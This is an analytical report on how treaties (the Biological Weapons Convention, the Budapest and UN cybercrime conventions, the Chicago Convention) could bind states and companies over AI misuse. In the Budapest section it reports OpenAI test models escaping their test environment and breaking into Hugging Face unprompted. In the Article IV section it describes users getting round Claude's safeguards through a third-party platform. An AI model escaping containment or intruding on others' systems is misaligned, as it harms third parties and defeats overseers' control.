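Because of Biopreparat, many governments came to believe that the convention needed inspectors, and in 1994 the parties agreed to negotiate a protocol that would provide them. Under the draft, states would have declared relevant sites, including some commercial ones, and an international organisation would have visited them and investigated suspicious ones. According to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, negotiators never agreed on export controls or the scope of the visits, and many parts of the text were still in dispute by early 2001.

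In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and declined to propose amendments, arguing that the protocol would not detect violations and would endanger both American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without agreement.

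The American objection had some merit. A government can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample in days, using the same tanks that make vaccines, and then sterilise the tanks. Visitors might find nothing at a guilty site and clear it. But visits can deter cheating without catching every case, and refusing them left the parties with no routine way to check compliance. It also let countries that disliked the draft for other reasons leave the blame to the United States.

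### How chemical plants live with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that governments can open private factories to foreign inspectors. Article VI requires parties to regulate activities involving chemicals on three lists, or schedules, and VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* adds that they must do so without hampering economic and technological development. A company that makes or uses listed chemicals above set quantities must declare this to its own government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. Many plants that make no listed chemicals but have the equipment to do so must also file declarations.

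In recent years the OPCW has normally carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, though the pandemic cut the number sharply in 2020. The largest share, 169, goes to ordinary organic-chemical plants. Around 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so many can go decades without a visit, though riskier ones are inspected more often. The OPCW gives a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and may stay up to four days. It gives an ordinary plant five days' notice and stays for one day.

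Firms also feared for their secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its negotiators dealt with this in detail. Inspectors sign personal secrecy agreements and may collect only what they need to check the declaration. If they want a photograph or a sample, the plant's own staff or a government escort can take it. The OPCW classifies what it receives and limits who can read it, and a special commission hears disputes over leaks. American law goes further. If a company refuses entry, officials must get a warrant, and a company whose trade secrets leak through an inspector can sue the United States government for its losses. Congress also barred samples from leaving the country for analysis, which protects firms but makes inspections less effective.

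Chemical companies had a commercial reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it. In 1997 the American industry's trade association warned the Senate that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed, and that difference probably mattered as much as the science.

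Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only what states declare, and Syria joined in 2013 without declaring its whole programme. Any party can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but none is known to have done so. The industrial regime therefore works best as a check on firms in states that are trying to comply.

### The negotiations in 2026

Verification returned to the Biological Weapons Convention's agenda in December 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Washington non-profit NTI, lists seven topics for the group's report, including national implementation, compliance and verification, and confidence-building. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The parties' annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled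 for three days but closed on the first, after the parties failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

Donald Trump had seemed to offer a way forward that September, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), this appeared to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but Trump spent less than two minutes on it and offered little substance.

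By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally settled 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to a secretariat calculation cited by Richard Guthrie of CBW Events in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create one mechanism to review scientific developments and another to support international cooperation. On verification, most of the agreed text concerns what future discussions might cover, so even full agreement on the draft would not subject any laboratory to inspection. NTI reported that governments still disagreed sharply over transfer controls, with some wanting easier access to materials and technology and others insisting on their right to refuse exports.

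The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish a report for the 2027 review conference. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* carried an appeal for consensus that week from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reported that individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. He thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, was an obvious choice.

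### Whether Article IV covers an AI developer

In September 2026 the American frontier lab Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* summarised five cases involving biology. In one, a researcher asked for help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. The researchers were using an outside platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent rejected prompts to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other labs.

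Anthropic did not accuse the researchers of planning harm. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it could not tell whether their work was legitimate. An AI developer therefore has the same difficulty as an official inspecting a laboratory freezer, but with less evidence, because it sees only a conversation and not the laboratory.

Suppose a model helped someone make a pathogen for use as a weapon. The state where that person worked would clearly owe a duty under Article IV, since the production took place on its territory. It would need a criminal law that applied regardless of the tools used, and would have to take reasonable care to enforce that law.

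The position of the lab's home state is less clear. The convention does not ban a general-purpose model, which is neither a biological agent nor designed to deliver one. If the user was in the same country, the duty to take "any necessary measures" to prevent production could include regulating those who supply the means, much as states already license the holders of dangerous pathogens. If the user was abroad, the production would be outside the home state's territory and, ordinarily, its jurisdiction. The treaty's ban on assistance would be of limited use against the home state, because it concerns the state's own conduct and does not mention help for private people. Resolution 1540 partly fills that gap by requiring every state to outlaw assistance to non-state actors who seek such weapons. However, a law against deliberate assistance would satisfy that wording, and a lab with poor safeguards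 is not deliberately assisting anyone. Section 175 has the same gap, since it punishes those who act knowingly.

The case against the home state would become stronger as models do more of the work. If an AI agent running in an American data centre designed a more lethal virus, a claimant could argue that part of the weapon's "development" took place in the United States, wherever the user was. The treaty does not define development, and the parties have never settled whether a design on a computer counts as development.

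Even where Article IV applies, it lets the state choose its measures, so it is hard to read into it a specific duty to license models or test them before release. A state that did nothing would be in a weaker position, because the harm could be enormous, which under the court rulings raises the standard of care, and because governments that receive reports like Anthropic's cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026) that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". If he is right, the US government has little to inspect or enforce, while *Pulp Mills* requires states to be vigilant in enforcing rules as well as to adopt them. Article IV therefore probably obliges a state to take some care over the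 labs in its territory, but a government could satisfy it with much less than most advocates of AI regulation want.

Nobody is likely to rule on the question soon. A party that suspects a breach can request consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself. Russia tried both routes in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and when it asked the Council to set up an investigation, only China voted with it.

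Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the Security Council by video on 23 September 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named bioterrorism as an example of AI misuse and urged governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists two further proposals: ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common standards for testing models and reporting serious incidents.

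On its own, the ban would add little to existing law. Article I already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires them to forbid everyone else from doing so. An agreement would change what labs do only if it specified the measures that Article IV leaves open, for example by requiring each party to make its labs test for biological capabilities, block dangerous requests and report attempts to the authorities. Amodei's proposals on testing and verification come closer to this than the ban does, but they are also harder to agree on, because they would raise the same questions about access and trade secrets that helped defeat the 2001 protocol.

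A narrow ban could still be a useful start, since no government would want to defend the practice. But the American response at the same meeting was discouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A year earlier, the US president had offered the UN an AI system to check whether other states were making biological weapons.

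## The Budapest Convention and company liability for computer crime

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lists the crimes that every party must outlaw, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention leaves each party to decide which laws it needs. One article of the Budapest Convention deals with companies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in November 2001, and it took effect in 2004.

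The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Another 13 states, including South Korea and Mexico, have been invited to join. Large states outside the convention include China, India, Indonesia and Russia. Russia never signed, although it belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022. The convention has also influenced many countries that have not joined. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, about 85 per cent of states have drawn on it when writing their own laws.

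### Shared offences and shared evidence

Articles 2 to 10 describe nine offences: illegal access to a computer system, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, misuse of hacking tools, computer-related forgery, computer-related fraud, child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement. Article 11 adds aiding these crimes and attempting some of them. Each party has an obligation of result to make these acts crimes in its own law. Common definitions make extradition easier because states usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. They may also stop offenders from moving to whichever party has the weakest law, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001).

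Illegal access, the basic hacking offence, means entering any part of a computer system "without right". A company that pays someone to test its own defences has given permission, so the tester does not commit this offence. Parties may narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the intruder bypassed a security measure or had a dishonest purpose.

Article 22 requires each party to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. This is usually read to cover attacks launched from the country and attacks from abroad on computers inside it. Each party should also claim jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit abroad, though it may opt out of this. When several parties claim the same case, they consult, where appropriate, about which of them should prosecute.

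The convention's rules on evidence apply to any crime with electronic evidence, including crimes the convention does not define. A party can ask another to preserve data, and then to search for it and hand it over. Each party keeps a contact point open 24 hours a day for urgent requests. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, investigators in that company's country could ask the lab's home state to secure the agent's logs, even before they knew whether any person had committed a crime. The home state may refuse some requests, for instance if it thinks helping would harm its security.

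The convention has no counterpart to the duty of prevention in the Biological Weapons Convention. The nearest thing to a duty of care is in Article 13, which requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions. In *Implementation of Article 13 Budapest Convention by Parties and Observers*, a draft study for the committee of parties that oversees the treaty, Walden (2016) argued that a party with no basic enforcement strategy or resources could be in breach regardless of its criminal code. The committee's final version, which has the same title (Council of Europe, 2017), still called a basic strategy necessary but dropped the reference to breach. A state's failure ever to prosecute computer crime would therefore be hard to defend, but no party has expressly agreed that it would violate the treaty.

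### What makes a company liable

Article 12 requires parties to be able to hold companies liable in two situations. The first is when someone in a leading position, such as a director, commits one of the convention's offences for the company's benefit, using a power to represent the company, take decisions for it or exercise control within it.

Between 2013 and 2015, staff at Ticketmaster, the American ticket seller, used passwords from a former employee of a smaller rival to access the rival's systems. A Ticketmaster division head pleaded guilty in 2019, and in December 2020 the company agreed to pay a $10 million criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid trial. The American rule on employees' crimes did not require prosecutors to prove that a leading person was involved, but the facts would probably have met the stricter test in Article 12.

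The second situation involves crimes by ordinary staff. The company is liable if a leading person's "lack of supervision or control" made possible an offence that someone acting under the company's authority committed for its benefit. The Explanatory Report interprets supervision as taking appropriate and reasonable measures to prevent such crimes. What is reasonable depends on the type and size of the business and on established good practice. Companies do not have to monitor all their employees' messages.

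An internet provider is not liable under Article 12 merely because a customer used its network for a crime, since the customer does not act under the provider's authority. By the same reasoning, a lab would not be liable if a customer used its model to hack a bank, unless the lab's own people intended to help.

Parties can make the company's liability criminal, civil or administrative. Some countries, including Germany, do not generally apply criminal law to companies. Whatever form a party chooses, the sanctions must include financial ones.

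### When nobody meant to break in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. The convention's drafters did not have such a case in mind. All its offences require intent, and Article 12 bases a company's liability on an offence by a human being. For ordinary staff, the treaty specifies "a natural person acting under its authority". The Explanatory Report mentions a company's "employees or agents", but these agents are human, such as a contractor or a sales representative.

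How much this matters depends on what people at the company knew. If an executive tells an AI agent to steal a competitor's files, the agent is a tool like any other hacking software, the executive has the necessary intent, and Article 12 applies as usual.

The law is less certain if staff foresaw that an agent might well break into other people's systems and ran it anyway. The drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to each country. Under German criminal law, someone who foresees a result and accepts it generally acts intentionally. English law is narrower, and a result that someone did not want usually counts as intended only if it was virtually certain and the person knew that. A lab's decision to run the agent could therefore be a crime in one party to the Convention but not in another.

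If nobody foresaw the break-in, there is probably no offence under the convention. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) calls this a responsibility gap. The software cannot have criminal intent, and the people around it may not have had any either. With no human offender, neither part of Article 12 applies, however badly the company supervised its agent. Article 12 also requires that the crime benefit the company, and it is hard to say what a lab gains when a test goes wrong.

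### Recklessness, supervision and civil claims

Walden notes that national law can go further than the treaty by punishing recklessness or negligence, or by imposing strict liability, which requires no fault. Some parties already punish recklessness, but mostly for the damage an intruder does and not for the intrusion itself. One American offence, for example, covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly damages it, so it does not apply if no person meant to enter.

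Britain's Computer Misuse Act looks more promising, because under section 3 a person can commit the offence by "causing an act to be done". A prosecutor could argue that whoever started an agent caused what it did. But HSF Kramer, an international law firm, doubted in July 2026 that the section's recklessness test would cover an operator who did not know the agent would act against someone else's computer. Section 3 also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. No court has decided the point.

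Another reply is to interpret supervision broadly enough to cover software. If a company must take reasonable steps to stop its staff from hacking, it seems odd to excuse the company when it gives software the same access and supervises it less closely. Article 12 sets only a minimum, so a national parliament could accept that argument and make companies liable for failing to control their AI agents. Britain's "failure to prevent" offences for bribery and fraud are a comparable model. A court could not easily reach the same result by interpreting a statute that copied Article 12, because the statute would explicitly require that a natural person committed a crime.

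Krook would hold developers liable through rules on corporate governance and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. The usual objection is that it is unfair to punish a company for something it could not have predicted. That objection is reasonable when an office assistant does something bizarre, but much weaker when a lab is measuring how well a model can hack, since an attempt to escape the test environment is one of the first things the lab should expect.

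Civil claims avoid much of the difficulty over intent. HSF Kramer thinks that ordinary negligence principles could cover the design of a test and any missing safeguards. The victim would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care and caused the loss through carelessness. It is less clear whether a company is automatically liable for what its AI agent does, as an employer often is for an employee who breaks the law at work. Negligence claims would probably be the most useful remedy for a hacked company, but they arise under national law rather than the Budapest Convention, and the victim must find the money and evidence for a lawsuit.

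According to the Council of Europe's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention's committee of parties gave a group until the end of October 2026 to study the links between AI and cybercrime and recommend further action. This could lead to a guidance note, a kind of document the committee has already used to explain how the 2001 text applies to botnets and newer malware. A note could encourage parties to treat knowingly taking a serious risk as intent, but removing the words "natural person" from Article 12 would take an amendment or a new protocol.

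Until then, a party whose law does not cover an unintended intrusion by an AI agent is probably not in breach of the convention. A state that complained about a foreign lab's agent would need to rely on another rule, such as the general duty from *Corfu Channel*.

### Prosecutions of companies

Little is known about how well Article 12 works even against human hackers. The committee of parties has assessed data preservation, international cooperation, sanctions, and the search and seizure of stored data, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY assessments* (2025). It has not devoted an assessment round to company liability. The best evidence comes from the 2017 report on sanctions, which drew on replies from 47 parties and four observer states.

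As of 2017, almost all the countries in the committee's report had some way of punishing companies. Armenia reported that it had none. Japan reported that companies could be criminally liable for only three of the nine offences: interception, child abuse images and copyright infringement. A company there faced no criminal penalty for illegal access, although it could have to pay damages. The committee made no findings against individual countries, so it did not tell Armenia or Japan to change its law.

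Fines varied widely. Poland capped them at 3 per cent of the company's revenue in the year of the offence, while Hungary's limit was three times the financial gain. Montenegro set fines at between two and a hundred times the damage. If an AI agent committed an intrusion, a lab that gained nothing from it would face almost no fine under a formula based on gain. Some countries could also dissolve a company, revoke its licence, bar it from public contracts or put it under a court's supervision.

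Only 19 countries supplied statistics on cybercrime cases. Italy recorded 48 prosecutions of companies for the convention's offences from 2010 to 2015, compared with about 6,700 recorded offences in all. The committee concluded that successfully prosecuting companies remained "a complex and uncommon practice". However, it mentioned a Japanese advertising firm that had tricked smartphone users into downloading a virus, which copied their contacts so the firm could send spam to those contacts. A court fined the company and its director and gave the director a suspended prison sentence.

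In 2011 a French court fined the energy company EDF €1.5 million after a private investigator hired by its security staff hacked a Greenpeace campaigner's computer. An appeal court acquitted the company in 2013. French law makes a company criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so the outcome of a prosecution can depend on the position of the person who ordered the crime.

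The low numbers do not prove that the law has no deterrent effect, since prosecutors often find it easier to charge the individual and many companies have little reason to hack anyone. But with so few cases, there is hardly any case law on what counts as proper supervision, even of people. A court dealing with a badly supervised AI agent would have little precedent to follow.

### The UN convention signed in Hanoi

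Russia had long wanted a global treaty to replace the Budapest Convention. EU governments consistently opposed its attempts, according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded policy project. The UN General Assembly nonetheless adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Help Net Security reported in *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* that it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

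Four large states that are not parties to the Budapest Convention have signed the UN convention. China and Russia signed in Hanoi, and India and Indonesia followed in September 2026. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, but GI-TOC, a Geneva-based research group on organised crime, noted that the country had not ruled out signing. *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, reports that a Russian prosecution official put the total at 95 signatories in October 2026.

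Signing the UN Convention against Cybercrime does not make a state a party, and the treaty takes effect only 90 days after its fortieth ratification. Qatar ratified first, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records Azerbaijan's ratification in April 2026. In late November, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) still described the convention as untested in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

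Article 18 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which covers companies, is shorter than Article 12 of the Budapest Convention. It requires each party to establish the liability of companies for "participation in the offences", consistent with its own legal principles, and does not mention leading persons, supervision or benefit to the company. A party could therefore punish a lab without identifying a guilty director, or adopt a test so narrow that no company ever met it. The offences still require intent, so they remain difficult to apply to the actions of AI agents.

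The UN convention is stronger on disputes between states. Article 63 lets a party take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice if the two sides cannot organise an arbitration, whereas the Budapest Convention requires both sides to agree on where to take it. But parties to the UN convention may opt out of this route to the Court, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Qatar and Vietnam have done so. Qatar also rejected the three articles on offences involving child abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

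The human-rights objections mainly concern evidence. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, note that the treaty lets states collect and share electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one that carries a prison term of four years or more. They warn that government agencies, including intelligence services, will be able to trade data very easily. A government that punishes criticism with four or more years in prison could use the treaty to ask other countries for evidence against its critics.

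Supporters of the UN convention fairly point out that the Budapest Convention also covers evidence of any crime, without a four-year threshold, and that the UN text lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think it is meant to punish someone for political opinions or religion. Poorer states also want the help with investigations that the UN treaty promises. But the right to refuse protects nobody when both governments want to cooperate. Membership also matters, because the UN convention is open to every state, while a state can join the Budapest Convention only after the existing parties agree to invite it. For an AI company that stores millions of users' conversations, demands for data are likely to matter sooner than prosecutions under Article 18.

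Governments have not settled how much outsiders may scrutinise the use of the UN Cybercrime Convention. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on the role of civil-society groups at meetings of the parties, and Anjum and Abdalla report concern about proposals to restrict references to conditions in particular countries. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as a further opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

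## Aviation safety standards and the companies they govern

International rules govern the work of airlines and aircraft makers more closely than that of laboratories or software companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes detailed safety standards and audits the national regulators that apply them. States can also refuse entry to airlines from countries with weak regulators, which gives governments a commercial reason to supervise their own companies properly.

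Fifty-two governments signed the Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation in December 1944, and 193 states are now parties. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive" sovereignty over its airspace. A foreign airline therefore needs the state's permission to run a regular service there, and the state can make safety a condition.

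### From an ICAO standard to an airline's certificate

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits the parties to making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and directs ICAO to adopt international standards. ICAO's 36-state Council adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote and puts it in one of the convention's 19 annexes. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all parties object, so governments do not have to ratify each one. Technical rules can therefore change much faster than the offences in the Budapest Convention.

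Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard that it finds impracticable, but it must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules must notify ICAO within 60 days. ICAO then tells the other parties, who can decide how to respond.

Each party turns the standards into national rules and applies them to companies through certificates. For example, when Kenya Airways buys a Boeing 787, the US Federal Aviation Administration has already approved the design by issuing a type certificate. Kenya registers the aircraft, issues its certificate of airworthiness and licenses the pilots. It also gives the airline an operator's certificate, which it can suspend if the airline neglects maintenance or training. Boeing and Kenya Airways cannot do business without these documents.

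Article 33 lets the aircraft fly abroad without a fresh inspection by every country on its route. The other parties must recognise Kenya's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if Kenya's requirements are "equal to or above" ICAO's minimum standards. A similar rule in one of the annexes covers operators' certificates. Article 33 does not mention how well a state enforces its requirements, but the United States and the European Union also refuse to rely on a regulator that has good rules but does not apply them.

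### What the state of design owes to the others

The state of design is the state with jurisdiction over the company responsible for an aircraft's design. This is the United States for Boeing and France for Airbus, although the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, now carries out France's duties in that role. Most of the duties of a state of design are in Annex 8, on airworthiness. The state must satisfy itself that a design meets the standards before approving it.

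The state of design's duties continue for as long as the aircraft fly. It must collect fault reports from airlines around the world, decide whether the design or the maintenance needs to change, and send mandatory safety information to every state that has reported having the aircraft type on its register. Those states must then adopt the measures or decide for themselves what to do. If an aircraft crashes abroad, the state of design may send representatives to take part in the investigation. The developer's home state thus has a continuing duty to the countries where people use the product, which neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Budapest Convention imposes.

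Article 33 does not oblige states to accept a type certificate. Small regulators commonly accept the approval of the FAA or EASA as it stands. Larger ones validate it under bilateral agreements, usually by examining selected features and relying on the original regulator for the rest.

### A penalty aimed at an airline

Article 87 of the Chicago Convention is unusual because it penalizes a company. If two member states cannot settle a dispute about the convention by negotiation, either may take it to the ICAO Council, and the losing state may appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. If the Council decides that an airline is not complying with the final ruling, every member state must bar that airline from its airspace.

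There is no record of ICAO barring an airline from member states' airspace under Article 87 of the Chicago Convention. Disputes take years, and the Council consists of governments that are reluctant to judge one another. It first decided the merits of a dispute between states in 2025, when it held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. There has also been little need for Article 87, because a regulator can ground a dangerous airline within hours without a Council ruling.

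### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO began regular, mandatory safety audits of its member states in 1999. The auditors examine the national regulator, not the airlines. They ask several hundred standard questions in eight areas, which Deneys, a South African law firm, lists as legislation, organisation, licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily.

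Nigeria's aerodromes provide an example. In 2023 the auditors found 53 unsatisfactory answers in that area, and African Pilot (2026) reports that a follow-up mission in April 2026 gave it a preliminary score of 95.16 per cent. These figures fit a list of 124 applicable questions:

| | Satisfactory answers | Applicable questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 audit | 71 | 124 | 57.3% |
| April 2026 mission | 118 | 124 | 95.2% |

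Nigeria had therefore corrected 47 of the 53 failings. Its score across all areas rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent.

The worldwide average audit score was 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly an average of 67.71 per cent for the end of 2024, when 133 of the 187 audited states scored at least 60 per cent. ICAO's *USOAP Report* puts the average for 2022 to 2024 at 68.67 per cent, so the latest rise may be smaller than the Assembly figure suggests.

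In the Assembly figures, states scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14 per cent), inspecting companies after certification (63.07 per cent) and employing enough qualified staff (63.21 per cent). States can pass an aviation law more easily than they can pay inspectors for decades, and the low scores are mostly for the enforcement that the International Court of Justice required in *Pulp Mills*.

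The score is a rough measure. Every question has equal weight, so a missing manual can lower a state's score as much as a missing inspector. ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue* notes that the questions cover only a sample of the standards. Scores also go out of date. ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, it would need about fifteen years to cover all the states it has audited, although it also does smaller checks. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), a deputy director of the audit branch said it should explore time limits for old results.

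States can also delay an audit. The 2025 programme had seven postponements. ICAO completed 20 activities that year, recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985. By the end of 2024, six members, including Somalia and Yemen, had never been audited.

### What a significant safety concern triggers

A low score has no automatic consequence. ICAO reacts faster to a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting a company use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO gives the state a short time to fix the problem. If the state fails, ICAO alerts all the other parties, and if the problem persists, it publishes the warning. It cannot ground aircraft, so what happens next depends on other governments.

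In early 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. That March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and ICAO published a warning in June. Thailand replaced its regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their certificates, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

At the end of 2024, nine ICAO safety concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Russia's case shows the limits of ICAO's warnings. After Western sanctions in 2022, its government let airlines keep flying hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft under Russian papers, without the consent of the states where they were registered. Russian airlines had already lost most of their Western routes, so a warning from ICAO did them little further harm.

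### American ratings and the European list

The audits matter mainly because large markets act on the same standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA had been relying on foreign regulators without checking them, and in 1992 it began to assess every country whose airlines fly to the United States. It places a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing services to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on their flights under American flight codes.

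The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored its Category 1 rating in September 2023. For more than two years, Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States, their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could still expand service between the two countries. Thailand did not regain Category 1 until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO withdrew its warning, so the FAA clearly makes its own judgments.

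The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines from its airspace. It created its list of banned airlines in 2006, after a charter jet of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed in 2004 with 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the company, but the French passengers did not know. According to the European Commission, the EU can ban all of a country's airlines if the country's regulator proves unable to meet its international duties.

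The EU's June 2026 list banned 154 airlines: 126 from 16 states with inadequate supervision, 22 from Russia, and six others because of their own records, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. The total was 129 in December 2024, according to the European Commission (2024). The EU can also relax a ban in stages. It banned TAAG Angola Airlines in 2007 and every other Angolan carrier in 2008. In 2009, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it moved TAAG to an annex that allows restricted flights.

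Both are market-access conditions, but they depend on the regulator's performance at least as much as the company's. A well-run airline can lose its routes because its government employs too few inspectors, which gives the airline a reason to lobby for better supervision at home. An airline that flies only domestic routes has no such incentive, and neither does a government whose carriers were never going to fly to Europe.

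### Whether the bans made flying safer

Bans have changed what regulators do. Kyrgyzstan was on the EU Air Safety List from its first edition until June 2026, and ch-aviation, a trade news service, reports that its regulator recently suspended five airlines' certificates, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get off the list. In *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), the European Commission credits the country with twenty years of progress in supervision. The Commission also says that states under scrutiny tend to improve to keep their airlines off the list, though it runs the list and has an interest in saying so.

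The evidence that audits and bans reduce accidents is much weaker. ICAO compared the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. Actual accidents fell steadily while traffic grew, and ended up far below the projection. But airlines also got better warning systems, engines and simulators in those years, and ICAO credits several initiatives besides its audits. The comparison has no group of similar countries without audits or bans, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

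A ban protects European passengers more surely than it protects the people of the listed country. In August 2008, two years after the EU banned Kyrgyz carriers, a Boeing 737 flown by the Kyrgyz airline Itek Air crashed near Bishkek on its way to Tehran, killing more than sixty people. Twenty years is also a long time for a sanction to take effect. The record shows at most that exclusion moves governments whose airlines want access to the market, and that better supervision probably prevents some crashes. Neither conclusion helps when the country with weak supervision is the United States.

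### How Boeing's staff approved parts of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, a type certified by one of the world's most respected regulators.

The 737 MAX was the latest version of a design from the 1960s, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the tail each time. On both flights that crashed, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

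American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate part of its official checks to a company's own staff. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans at an early stage, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

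The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But the employees who sign for the FAA depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey that a House of Representatives committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

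The FAA had not delegated the decision on what pilots needed to learn, but its officials still relied on Boeing for the facts. Believing that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions, they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Prosecutors later alleged that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled them about a change to MCAS. One stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

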